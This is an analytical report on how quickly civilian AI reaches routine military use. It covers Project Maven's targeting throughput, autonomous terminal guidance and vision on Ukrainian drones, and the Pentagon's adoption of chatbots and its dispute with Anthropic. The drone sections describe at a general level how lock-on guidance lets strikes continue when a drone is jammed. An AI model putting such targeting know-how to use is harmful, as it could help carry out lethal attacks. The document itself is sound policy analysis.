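Accounts of what Maven achieved rely mainly on two sets of numbers, one of which is how many targets staff can process a day. Steckler gives fewer than 100 before computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 after the addition of Claude, which the Pentagon has since removed from Maven. CSIS reports the same increases, tenfold from computer vision and a further fivefold from language models. Both sources rely on an NGA official quoted in *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson, so they don't independently confirm each other. CSIS notes that the official was anonymous.

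The other number is how many targets American forces struck, which was more than 13,000 in the first 38 days of Operation Epic Fury. Steckler takes this figure from a White House release of April 2026, and Stanley repeated it in September and credited Maven with helping. Central Command had published running totals during the campaign, including more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Manson cautioned in an interview with Tech Policy Press that the first day's total was not necessarily the result of AI.

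Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is an average of about 340 a day, only 7% of the claimed capacity of 5,000. Something other than processing speed must have limited the pace for most of the war, perhaps the supply of aircraft, munitions or worthwhile targets. The first day came closer to the claimed capacity, but planners can prepare an opening attack for weeks, so it is weak evidence of how fast the system works under pressure.

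The "before" figure is also hard to interpret. In Scarlet Dragon, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If that comparison is right, Maven mainly reduced the number of people needed, and a large enough staff could already work quickly without AI. The comparison is imperfect, however, because one team was in an exercise and the other was in a war.

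Neither set of numbers includes accuracy. At the same error rate, a system that handles ten times as many targets also makes ten times as many errors, and reviewers would have less time to catch them. At 1,000 targets a day, a single team working around the clock has 86 seconds for each one, and at 5,000 it has 17. Several teams can share the load, but nobody has published how many there were. CSIS asserts that the system speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rates. The Pentagon's inspector general evaluated Maven in 2019, but that report is classified. The public report of 2022 covers how officials managed the contracts, not how well the software found targets.

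The totals also don't measure success in the war. Steckler argues that the bombardment struggled to produce favourable results and compares its target counts to the tallies of sorties and bombs in Vietnam, which were a notoriously poor measure of progress. For the migration lag, the Iran figures are good evidence that commanders relied on Maven in a major war, though they only weakly indicate how much difference it made.

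### The lag to each milestone

The table measures time from the ImageNet result of October 2012. The founding memo separates the time before the Pentagon decided to act from the time it needed afterwards, though the memo is not one of the four milestones.

| Step | Event | Date | Years since ImageNet result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military research use | Early experiments with deep learning | Before April 2017 | Under 4.5 |
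| Decision to adopt | Memo founding Project Maven | April 2017 | 4.5 |
| First contract | Google signs | September 2017 | 4.9 |
| First operational use | Drone missions against ISIS | December 2017 | 5.2 |
| Routine use, early estimate | Contract for thousands of users at five commands | May 2024 | 11.6 |
| Routine use, late estimate | More than 100,000 users | September 2026 | 13.9 |

The contract date could be slightly late, because Cukor mentioned a relationship with a data-labelling company before Google had signed.

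The longest step was from first operational use to routine use, which took between 6.4 and 8.8 years. The next longest was the four and a half years before Work's memo. Labelling the data, building the computers and connecting the software to drone video took less than eight months, although these looked like the hardest technical obstacles. But the team had a narrow task and the backing of the Pentagon's second-ranking official, advantages that most projects lack.

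Some of the early delay was sensible, because image classifiers did not surpass human accuracy on ImageNet until 2015. First operational use came about two years later. The later delay is harder to judge because the product changed from software that found objects in video for analysts in 2017 to a platform for planning, logistics and strikes with 100,000 account holders in 2026. Most of that platform did not exist when the first algorithms were deployed. The Pentagon has never published a count of people who use only the object detection, and such a count might show that routine use began several years earlier.

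The earlier of the two dates for routine use is therefore the better one for image recognition. By 2024 the Pentagon was crediting Maven with helping to find targets for air strikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. The later date better measures how long an armed force takes to reorganise its work around a new kind of software.

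## Case history of consumer drones and their onboard vision

The small drones over Ukraine combine two civilian technologies. The airframe, with its motors, battery, camera and radio, came from toy makers and racing clubs. The software that lets some drones follow a target by themselves came from computer-vision research and from consumer drones that could film a moving person. The software spread to the battlefield much more slowly than the airframe, but talk of "AI drones" tends to merge the two and make them seem to have spread equally fast.

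### From camera drone to bomber

In 2010 the French company Parrot began selling the AR.Drone, a toy quadcopter flown from a phone. In January 2013 the Chinese company DJI released the Phantom, which came ready to fly and could carry a small camera. Both used a cheap onboard computer to keep four rotors in balance, so a beginner could fly them. By 2014 Islamic State was filming Syrian army bases from Phantoms, and by early 2017 it was dropping grenades from quadcopters on Iraqi troops in Mosul.

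Forces in Ukraine moved at about the same pace. They used drones from 2014 to scout and correct artillery fire, and by 2015 they were using them to drop explosives, according to *Game of drones* (2025) by OSW, a Warsaw think tank. OSW does not separate consumer quadcopters from other drones, so these are the earliest possible dates for consumer models.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, quadcopters became ordinary military equipment. Soldiers call the DJI Mavic, a folding camera drone, the "iPhone of drones" because it steadies itself and automates much of the flying. Volunteers raised money to buy drones for units that the state had failed to equip, and some people assembled them in home workshops. Units therefore flew many missions before there was any military contract for the drones.

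This also makes the official statistics hard to trust. Ukraine imported nearly 600,000 light drones from China in 2024, according to OSW's analysis of customs data, and made about 2.2 million drones of all kinds. Imports would then be about a fifth of the total. Yet the defence minister said 96.2% of the drones Ukraine's forces used that year were Ukrainian, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones made up over 96% of UAVs military used in 2024* (2024). Some imports probably went to civilians, and the minister may have left out drones that volunteers bought.

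### Racing parts and mass production

FPV drones come from a different hobby, drone racing. Pilots watch live video from the drone through goggles and control its tilt, turn and power by hand. The sport held its first American national championship in 2015. Racing drones are fast, agile and easy to build from separate parts, but hard to fly. Ukrainian workshops built drones from the same kinds of parts and attached an explosive to each.

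CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) places FPV drones with seven-inch propellers on the battlefield in 2022. Builders later moved to nine- and ten-inch propellers to carry heavier loads further. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) dates the arrival of FPV drones to 2023, when Ukraine was short of artillery shells. The drones were probably first used in 2022 and became widespread in 2023.

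The table gives Ukrainian drone output by year. The figures for all drones up to 2025 and the plan for 2026 come from Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026).

| Year | All drones | FPV drones | What the FPV figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 800,000 | No comparable figure | – |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | Over 1.5 million | Production, according to the defence minister |
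| 2025 | At least 4 million | 3 million | Expected deliveries to the armed forces |
| 2026 | 7 million planned | 8–9 million | Estimate by a soldier and former member of parliament |

The FPV figure for 2025 comes from The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (2025). It looks plausible, since Steckler's rate of roughly 9,000 drones deployed a day comes to about 3.3 million a year.

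The 2026 estimate is less certain. It comes from an interview with Yehor Firsov, the former member of parliament, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*. It exceeds the January plan for all types of drone, but Ukraine said that month that its factories could make more than 8 million FPV drones a year. By July President Volodymyr Zelensky was claiming output of 10 million drones a year, according to *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026). In October, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reported that the defence ministry's deliveries were also almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025. That is a rise of almost 270%, not the 370% in the headline, and it measures deliveries rather than production.

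In May 2026, *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs* (Romanenko, 2026) reported a Ukrainian military intelligence estimate that Russia planned to build 7.3 million FPV drones that year. An enemy's estimate of a plan is weak evidence of output, but it suggests that Russia and Ukraine are working on a similar scale. The United States makes about 100,000 combat drones a year.

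Organisations changed more slowly than workshops did. Ukrainian brigades formed their first drone assault companies at the beginning of 2023, and the country made drone forces a separate branch of its military in June 2024. The drones came from many small makers and differed widely in design and quality. In December 2024 the government began requiring suppliers to certify their drones, which slowed urgent purchases for the front. Six months later it opened an online system through which brigades in key sectors could order FPV drones directly from approved makers. In October 2025 the drone branch was still operating more than 250 models, according to OSW. The slow reorganisation largely fits Horowitz's theory that militaries can buy cheap drones quickly but take longer to build units around them.

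### What the onboard software does

A pilot can lose an FPV drone in its last few hundred metres for several reasons. Hills block the radio signal near the ground, and portable jammers around valuable equipment block it within about 200 to 300 metres. CSIS also reports signal delays of two to three seconds, during which a truck at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres. Three kinds of software address these problems, and a drone can carry one without the others.

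Target recognition finds objects in the video and labels them, for example as a tank or a truck. It does a smaller version of the work Maven's software did for analysts, but it runs on the drone. The usual range in combat has grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre.

Terminal guidance does not need to know what the target is. In The Fourth Law's system, which CSIS watched in a demonstration, an attack goes roughly as follows:

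1. The pilot flies the drone to the area by hand and finds a truck on the video feed.
2. The pilot flips a switch, and the software puts a red square around the truck.
3. One algorithm follows the truck from frame to frame, while a neural network keeps correcting its outline.
4. Another algorithm steers the drone towards it.
5. The drone completes the attack even if the radio link fails.

If the pilot locks on from outside the jammer's range, the drone no longer needs a control signal that the jammer could block. The pilot still chooses the target, so the drone's autonomy is much narrower than that of a drone that searches for its own targets.

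Navigation without satellite signals helps the drone reach the target area. The software compares successive camera images to estimate how far the drone has moved. Small errors build up over a long flight, so long-range drones also compare the ground below with stored satellite images. This matching works best at high altitude, and Steckler notes that low-flying FPV drones have no equivalent set of reference images. Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi drone can fly parts of its route by itself, but an operator mostly steers the final approach. On an FPV drone with terminal guidance, the operator flies the route and the software steers the final approach.

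### Which parts are civilian

Ukrainian developers start with open-source computer-vision software and publicly available models, then train the models on pictures of military equipment. The company ZIR System trained its target-recognition model on open-source data. It also uses ArduPilot, a free autopilot program that can fly a drone along a planned route. Cheap commercial processors run the models, and some larger drones carry Nvidia's Jetson computers. The module that combines the camera, processor and software is about the size of a bar of soap.

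The most direct case of civilian technology moving into military use is the American company Skydio. It began developing object tracking for consumer drones in 2014, so that a drone could follow and film an athlete, and later adapted the software for soldiers. But its older X2 drone did badly in Ukraine in 2022 because its radio used fixed frequencies, which Russian jammers could easily block. Skydio had designed it around US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American troops faced little jamming. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times before and while developing a replacement, and the company has shipped about 1,000 drones there.

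Civilian sources could not supply enough pictures of Russian vehicles from above, and in 2022 no commercial product could identify Russian equipment in drone footage. A team of volunteers therefore set common rules for labelling images and built a large military dataset. The team is now part of Avengers, a project of Ukraine's defence ministry. Drone makers can train models on selected parts of the dataset inside a protected system. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) describes the result as public models with secret training data. Maven's developers also found too few suitable images in civilian sources in 2017.

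Steckler points out that American weapons had target recognition, terminal guidance and backup navigation for decades before modern AI. Civilian technology made these functions cheap enough for a drone that flies once. CSIS put the price of The Fourth Law's module at $50 to $100 in March 2025, while Steckler put it at $300 in August 2026. The two figures may refer to different versions.

### The two migration lags

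The lags below start from the first popular consumer product or, for FPV drones, the first American national race. They are approximate because hobbyists were building drones before either date. In March 2016 DJI began selling the Phantom 4, which could follow a person the user selected on a screen. This was much less demanding than tracking a moving vehicle in order to attack it, but it meant consumers could buy the basic function.

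| Technology | Civilian start | First operational use | Lag in years | Routine use | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera quadcopter | 2013 | 2014, Islamic State | 1 | 2022, Ukraine | 9 |
| FPV drone | 2015 | 2022, Ukraine | 7 | 2024, Ukraine | 9 |
| Following a selected target | 2016 | 2023, Russia | 7 | No firm date | – |

Russia's Lancet-3 attack drone received machine vision in mid to late 2023, according to ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Ukraine demonstrated similar drones in March 2024 and began buying 10,000 with AI features that year, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built. Steckler wrote in August 2026 that many FPV drones had some AI. Nobody has published the share that do, so it is unclear whether terminal guidance has reached routine use.

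A long lag can reflect a lack of military need rather than difficulty in adapting the technology. Racing drones could have carried explosives in 2016, but armies with enough shells had little reason to try. Demand for terminal guidance similarly grew with jamming, which neutralised up to 75% of both sides' drones in 2024, according to estimates that OSW cites. Once the need arose, Ukraine took about two years to go from early use of FPV drones to making more than a million a year.

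### The claim of 70 to 80% success

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The figure has become the standard evidence that AI matters in the war in Ukraine. It comes from interviews, and Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the study and once advised the Ukrainian government, reports that people from several military organisations and companies agreed on it. The study describes no trial, number of flights or comparison group, and some of the companies sell autonomous navigation systems.

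The gain looks smaller against other baselines in the same study. Frontline operators said that most missions with cheap FPV drones succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, but highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. If commanders gave the first modules to their best pilots, the real improvement would be about 1.4 to 2.7 times. The study's summary figure of "three to four times" also does not match its ranges, since going from 15% to 75% is a fivefold rise.

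It is also unclear what counts as success. The interviewees were content with a hit within a "reasonable radius" of the target, and terminal guidance often can't pick out the weak point of a tank. OSW reports that the accuracy of Ukrainian drones rose from 30% in 2022 to 70% in 2024, when very few had AI. It also estimates that 60 to 80% of FPV strikes still fail to destroy their targets. A drone can reach a tank without destroying it, so these figures can all be true if they measure different things, but then they aren't directly comparable. The CSIS rate could also leave out drones that crashed before the pilot had a target to lock on to.

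CSIS adds that a unit with the software needs one or two drones per target rather than eight or nine. This claim follows almost directly from the success rates, so it doesn't separately confirm them. At a success rate of 12%, a unit needs about eight drones on average for one success, and at 75% it needs 1.3.

Russia claimed a 77.7% hit rate for the Lancet by mid-2024. Ruzic (2026) reports this figure in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, published by the US Army War College, along with about 2,800 strikes that open-source trackers had documented, but acknowledges that secrecy prevents outsiders from checking how often Russian systems fail. Each Lancet also costs $30,000 to $35,000, far more than an FPV drone.

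The module could still be worth buying even if the true gain is much smaller. Suppose a drone costs $500 and reaches its target 15% of the time, so each success costs about $3,300 in drones. A $300 module raises the price to $800 and pays for itself if the success rate exceeds 24%. At 75%, the cost per success falls to about $1,070. Ukrainian units therefore had good reason to try the module, even though the estimate of 70 to 80% is poor evidence of how well the software works.

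### Pilots, small computers and fibre-optic cable

Every unmanned system in Ukraine still needs at least one pilot, and many need a crew, according to Steckler. Terminal guidance makes the pilot's job easier. Soldiers can learn to use it in half an hour to a day, while manual FPV flying takes many hours of practice. But someone still has to find the target and decide whether it is worth attacking. ISW notes that drones with machine vision rely on people to tell targets apart.

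Weight and power limit what the drone can do alone. The best object-detection models that fit on small onboard computers perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions, according to Steckler. A larger computer and extra sensors would help, but they need a bigger battery, which leaves less room for explosives. Cheap analogue cameras also send the software a blurred picture. Both armies use decoys and camouflage, so developers have to retrain their models repeatedly. Once the drone finds a tank, it must tell whether the tank is working or burnt out, which is harder than finding it.

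Fibre-optic cable avoids most of these problems. The drone unwinds a thin cable as it flies, and the cable carries clear video to the pilot with almost no delay. Neither jammers nor hills can block the signal. But the drone is more expensive and less agile, and it carries a smaller explosive charge because the spool and larger battery add weight.

Ukraine had early versions of cable-controlled drones in 2023 but dropped them to concentrate on AI. Russia introduced its own in the summer of 2024 and used them in large numbers from early 2025, when they helped push Ukrainian troops out of Russia's Kursk region. Ukraine tested new models that March and delivered the first to its forces in April. Its decision to focus on autonomy had left it behind Russia for about a year.

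Drones controlled by cable are still competitive. The Ukrainian company SkyFall and its British partner won the first phase of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition with a fibre-optic drone that scored 99.3 out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. SkyFall may be able to combine cable with software, as it plans to open a high-volume drone factory in Germany with Auterion, a company that grew out of the open-source autopilot PX4 (Singsit, 2026, *Auterion and SkyFall plan German drone factory for Ukraine*).

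### Swarms in late 2026

In a true swarm, drones exchange information and divide up the work without waiting for a person to direct each one. In March 2025, CSIS found only small swarming experiments in Ukraine. In January 2026, the head of The Fourth Law, which has a commercial interest in autonomy, called the state of swarming "overstated". By August, Steckler still considered the technology immature, noting that at least one pilot remained in control and that an enemy could jam the radio links between the drones.

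In September the British government offered up to twelve companies access to Ukraine's Avengers data, which contains more than six million detected objects, to train models for drone swarms. Großwald's *UK Opens Ukraine's Avengers Dataset to up to Twelve British Firms* (2026) reported that officials would choose the companies within weeks. Britain is at the research milestone because it is still recruiting firms to train its models, regardless of what experimental units may be doing in Ukraine.

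Less ambitious autonomy has moved further into military use. The Bumblebee, a drone whose development the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt funded, can complete the final phase of an attack by itself. According to Ruzic, it had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025 and has flown thousands since. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. The attack showed that soldiers could fight from farther behind the front, but it did not show that AI could replace them, because people operated all of the machines remotely.

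### Ukraine, Russia and the US Army

Ruzic argues that shortages and sanctions forced Russia to choose cheap weapons and improve them within weeks of seeing them fail. Ukraine moves at a similar speed because engineers work next to the units that use their products, and the government programme Brave1 can bring civilian technology into combat within weeks. Western weapons programmes typically take five to ten years. The comparison is a little unfair because Ruzic sets months of improvements to existing drones against the whole life of a Western programme, but the dates from the front support the basic point. Russia was about half a year ahead with machine vision, and Ukraine closed a gap of less than a year in fibre-optic drones.

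Even during the war, officials at the highest levels in Ukraine resisted first FPV drones and later fibre-optic ones because they seemed low-tech, according to the defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska, whom Steckler quotes. That resistance eventually ended because Ukraine was losing ground to an enemy who used them. The US Army faced no such enemy and kept trying to pair Shadow drones with Apache helicopters until 2025.

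In Iraq in 2006, an Army unit called Task Force ODIN combined Apaches with several types of armed and unarmed drone and kept changing its equipment and methods. The colonel in charge of the brigade involved later said that pairing Apaches with drones raised the mission success rate from 80% to as much as 95%. The commander's estimate has the same weaknesses as the Ukrainian figures, but it gave the Army a good reason to continue.

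In 2014 the Army made it standard to pair Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, mainly to fill the gap left by its retiring scout helicopters. It chose the Shadow because soldiers knew the aircraft and an Apache pilot could take control of it. The drone was to find and mark targets for the helicopter. In 2016 the general in charge of the Army's aviation centre rejected calls for more drones, warning that "you start taking away from manned platforms". Horowitz's theory predicts this kind of resistance from pilots.

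The programme used millions of working hours and hundreds of millions of dollars, but officers had little to gain from reporting that it did not work. Steckler's squadron won an award as the Army's best aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing, although the Shadow was by then badly out of date.

American forces can field weapons faster when they accept simple designs. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 to build LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. The drone was flying in combat less than a year later. LUCAS was based on an enemy's weapon rather than a civilian product, and one small order does not show that the Army could build units around drones as Ukraine has. But the speed of the project makes a lack of technology a poor explanation for the Shadow's lost decade.

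## Case history of language models in the United States and Israel

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A little over three years later, on 9 December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil and offered a similar chatbot to nearly all of its three million military and civilian staff. Image recognition took more than eleven years to reach thousands of users in the same organisation. Chatbots are easier to adopt because they require no drones, cameras or new units, and many soldiers had probably already tried one at home.

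### From the first trials to GenAI.mil

The first well-publicised military trial of language models came seven months after ChatGPT's release. In July 2023 Bloomberg reported that Matthew Strohmeyer, an Air Force colonel, was testing five models in a Pentagon exercise and had given them secret data. One request that might have taken staff hours or days took ten minutes. In August Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, set up Task Force Lima to work out where generative AI would help and where it was too risky.

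OpenAI's general ban on military use of its models was another obstacle. In January 2024, the company replaced the ban with narrower limits, such as a rule against using the models to develop weapons.

The armed services also built their own tools. In June 2024 the Air Force Research Laboratory launched NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot for drafting, summarising and coding on the military's unclassified network. The Air Force could give staff a chatbot without waiting for a company to get its product accredited, but it then had to maintain the tool itself.

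Some classified networks got commercial models before most office computers did. In May 2024, 14 months after OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public, Microsoft put the model on a top-secret government cloud with no internet connection. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) reports that this took 18 months, which must include work Microsoft did before the public release. At that point, intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit the service.

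Claude reached a classified network faster. In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that it was available in Palantir's software at Impact Level 6, the Secret level. The newest model family in the announcement, Claude 3.5, had been public since June, so the lag was under five months. Palantir already had an accredited environment, which saved Anthropic most of the work that Microsoft had to do. Both projects were also much smaller than a portal for three million people.

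In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. It launched GenAI.mil in December, with Google's Gemini as the only model. On launch day, a pop-up on office computers read "I want YOU to use AI". People in one senior Army official's office wondered whether it was a hacking attempt, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*.

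Within two months, five of the six military services had made GenAI.mil their main AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. In April 2026 Gavin Kliger, the Pentagon's chief data officer, called the growth in use "organic". But the previous December, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered every member of the department to log in and make AI part of their daily work. Military Times (2026) reported that the Navy had also told all its commands to move to GenAI.mil by 30 April.

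The Maduro raid of January 2026 appears to be the earliest American operation publicly linked to a language model. Claude's use in the war against Iran, which began on 28 February, is better documented.

| Milestone | Event | Date | Months since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military research use | Trial of five models in an exercise | July 2023 | 7 |
| First contract | Direct contracts with four AI companies | June–July 2025 | 30–31 |
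| First operational use | Raid in Venezuela, as reported | January 2026 | 37 |
| Routine use, earliest date | GenAI.mil opens | December 2025 | 36 |

The contract date is too late because the Pentagon was already getting models through Microsoft and Palantir. Earlier operations could also have been kept secret. The date for routine use is probably too early, since it marks when staff could first open the portal rather than when they came to depend on it.

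Language models also look faster than image recognition in the table partly because the table counts image recognition from a research breakthrough, the ImageNet result of 2012, and language models from a finished product, ChatGPT. A fairer starting point might be May 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3, which showed how much a language model could gain from size alone. Counted from then, the first reported operation came after about 5.6 years, slightly longer than the 5.2 years for image recognition. Routine use still came much sooner, after 5.5 years at the earliest, compared with 11.6 for image recognition.

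### The 30-day rule

The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Pentagon, wants to be able to deploy the newest AI models "within 30 days of public release". Hegseth wrote in a strategy memo signed on 9 January that the "Department cannot be working off models that are months or years old". The memo orders the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to agree a schedule with AI companies to meet the 30-day target, and makes the target "a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition".

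*Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), advice to contractors from the law firm Holland & Knight, suggests that the Pentagon may now choose suppliers partly by how often they update their products. That would favour companies that already have a way to get their products accredited.

Hegseth's memo ordered a process that makes deployment within 30 days possible, which is weaker than requiring every new model to be deployed by then. The memo doesn't define "deployed", so a preview for selected users might count. It also doesn't set separate deadlines for classified and unclassified networks, although installing a model on a classified network is much harder.

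To speed things up, the memo creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth accepted that moving quickly carries risks, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how reliably a model does what people intend.

A deadline makes sense when companies release better models every few months, because a military that takes half a year to approve each one will always be using old software. But 30 days is a short time for the security checks. A former defence official told Tucker that preparing a model for GenAI.mil was "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency builds a separate environment for the model, which means finding computing power and keeping track of what each user is allowed to see. The National Security Agency then looks for ways attackers could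 get in or the model could get out. Some of this work carries over to the next version, but tests of how one model behaves may not.

### How old the models were

The lags below are for individual model versions, measured from public release to availability on GenAI.mil.

| Model | Public release | Available on GenAI.mil | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 | 27 April 2026 | 131 days |
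| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | April 2026 | About 8 weeks |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 0 days |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 179 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Early July 2026 | Not yet there on 31 August | More than 7 weeks |
| Grok | Version not published | 31 August 2026 | Unknown |

Only Gemini 3.5 Flash clearly met the target. Gemini 3 Flash was public before Hegseth signed the memo, but it reached the Pentagon's AI portal 108 days after the signing. Salcedo (2026), in *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*, reported the addition of both Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

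Gemini 3.1 Pro is a borderline case under the 30-day limit. Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public-sector business, said military users got it "only eight weeks behind" commercial customers, which is almost twice the limit. But Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) also reports that GenAI.mil users had been trying a preview for several weeks by then. If the preview counts as deployment, Google may have come close to 30 days.

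ChatGPT missed the limit by far more. The Pentagon announced the partnership in February 2026, and work on a version for sensitive data began that month. In June an OpenAI official expected it to launch in early July, but it launched on 31 August. It gave staff access to GPT-5.4, which was then almost six months old, about six times the limit. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that GPT-5.6 would follow "soon". GPT-5.4 would already have been four months old in early July, so the missed launch date explains only about a third of the lag.

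Other government customers waited less. GPT-5.4 reached federal users through Amazon's government cloud in June, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform*, so half of its six-month lag came after another government service already had it. DW reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in early July, and Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, found it available for government work by 4 August, about a month later. That access was through ChatGPT Enterprise, which had the general FedRAMP approval but not the military accreditation that GenAI.mil needs.

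GPT-5.4 is a slightly unfair test of how fast OpenAI can update, because the company was entering GenAI.mil for the first time while Google was updating a product already there. GPT-5.6 is a better test, but it had also missed the deadline by the day ChatGPT went live there. Dahut says Google is faster because it uses software to separate government customers within its commercial cloud, whereas competitors use physically separate data centres. Dahut was selling that cloud, but the explanation is consistent with the dates.

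Grok's version lag can't be calculated because the Department of War named no version in its launch announcement. xAI won its contract in July 2025 and agreed that December to put Grok on the portal, but staff could not use it there until the end of August 2026. In February, Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026) described ChatGPT as joining Grok and Gemini, although Grok would not be available for more than six months.

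The same model can also be less useful inside the Pentagon than outside. ChatGPT Mil started with chat, files, projects and customised chatbots, with other features to come later. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home could do the work of four hours on government systems. The official complained mainly about missing connections to email and other software, which a newer model would not fix.

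### Secret and top-secret networks

GenAI.mil opened for unclassified work only. Hegseth's memo calls for it to offer models "at all classification levels", but in June 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, still described higher levels as a plan, according to ExecutiveGov (2026).

Classified systems get their models separately, from different suppliers and by different methods. Officials at OpenAI and the Pentagon told Tucker that they did not want to use GenAI.mil's models for combat. OpenAI added that ChatGPT needs too much connectivity and computing power to suit combat. Yet by September, soldiers using the classified Maven system had newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok. The Pentagon has not published their version numbers or arrival dates, so the 30-day rule can't be tested on the networks where it would matter most in a war.

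Before 2026, much of this classified work depended on a single supplier. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model", meaning Claude. GPT-4 had been available to at least part of the government on Microsoft's top-secret cloud since 2024, but presumably few military systems used it.

### The dispute with Anthropic

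Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept two restrictions. The Pentagon could not use Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or for "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion. These restrictions were incompatible with Hegseth's January memo, which ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days.

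Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person involved. He also warned that AI could combine scattered personal data, much of it legal to buy, into a detailed picture of any American's life. In his view, the law had not caught up with what the technology could do, so a promise to obey the law was not enough protection.

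The Pentagon held that the law and elected officials, not a supplier, should determine how the armed forces use their tools. Its officials said they had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic feared. They objected to giving a company a say over military operations, particularly when its product was already part of many systems and could not be quickly removed.

Whether Anthropic's terms were reasonable depends largely on what existing law already prohibits. If it prohibits both uses, the terms would have restricted the Pentagon little further, and Anthropic would have gained little from them. If it allows either use, the two sides had a real disagreement about what the military should be free to do. The Pentagon's assurance that it planned neither use doesn't settle the question, because plans can change during a contract.

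On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful uses by 27 February. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from government systems. The war against Iran began a day later, while US Central Command was still using Claude. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days.

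### How long it took to replace Claude

The 180 days ran out on 2 September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The Pentagon missed its own deadline, by less than a month if Michael's forecast was right.

Moving 90% of the work took at most 195 days from Trump's order of 27 February. Finishing on 30 September would have taken 215 days, about seven months. No official appears to have publicly confirmed that the remaining 10% moved. The Pentagon has since become harder to check. In November, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon's AI office, now called the Super Intelligence Office, had removed most of its leadership from its website. Spokespersons would not confirm who runs Maven.

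The 90% is also hard to interpret, because Michael did not say what it was a percentage of. Ten small systems would be easier to move than one that many other programs rely on. Michael said that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". Maven was the most prominent user of Claude, so its early move suggests that a model is easier to replace when it runs on an integrator's platform. Palantir could change the model behind its own software, while elsewhere officials had to find and alter each system separately.

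Seven months is probably near the fast end for replacing a supplier across classified networks, because the Pentagon had a presidential order, accredited networks and several competitors already under contract. But it was also fighting a war for part of that time, which gave commanders a reason to keep software that worked. Michael said that soldiers using Maven liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either, but he was defending the Pentagon's side of the dispute and gave no test results.

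The courts had little effect on the timetable. The Pentagon had used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company had to sue in two courts. In late August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The other designation remained in force. Most of the work had probably moved by then.

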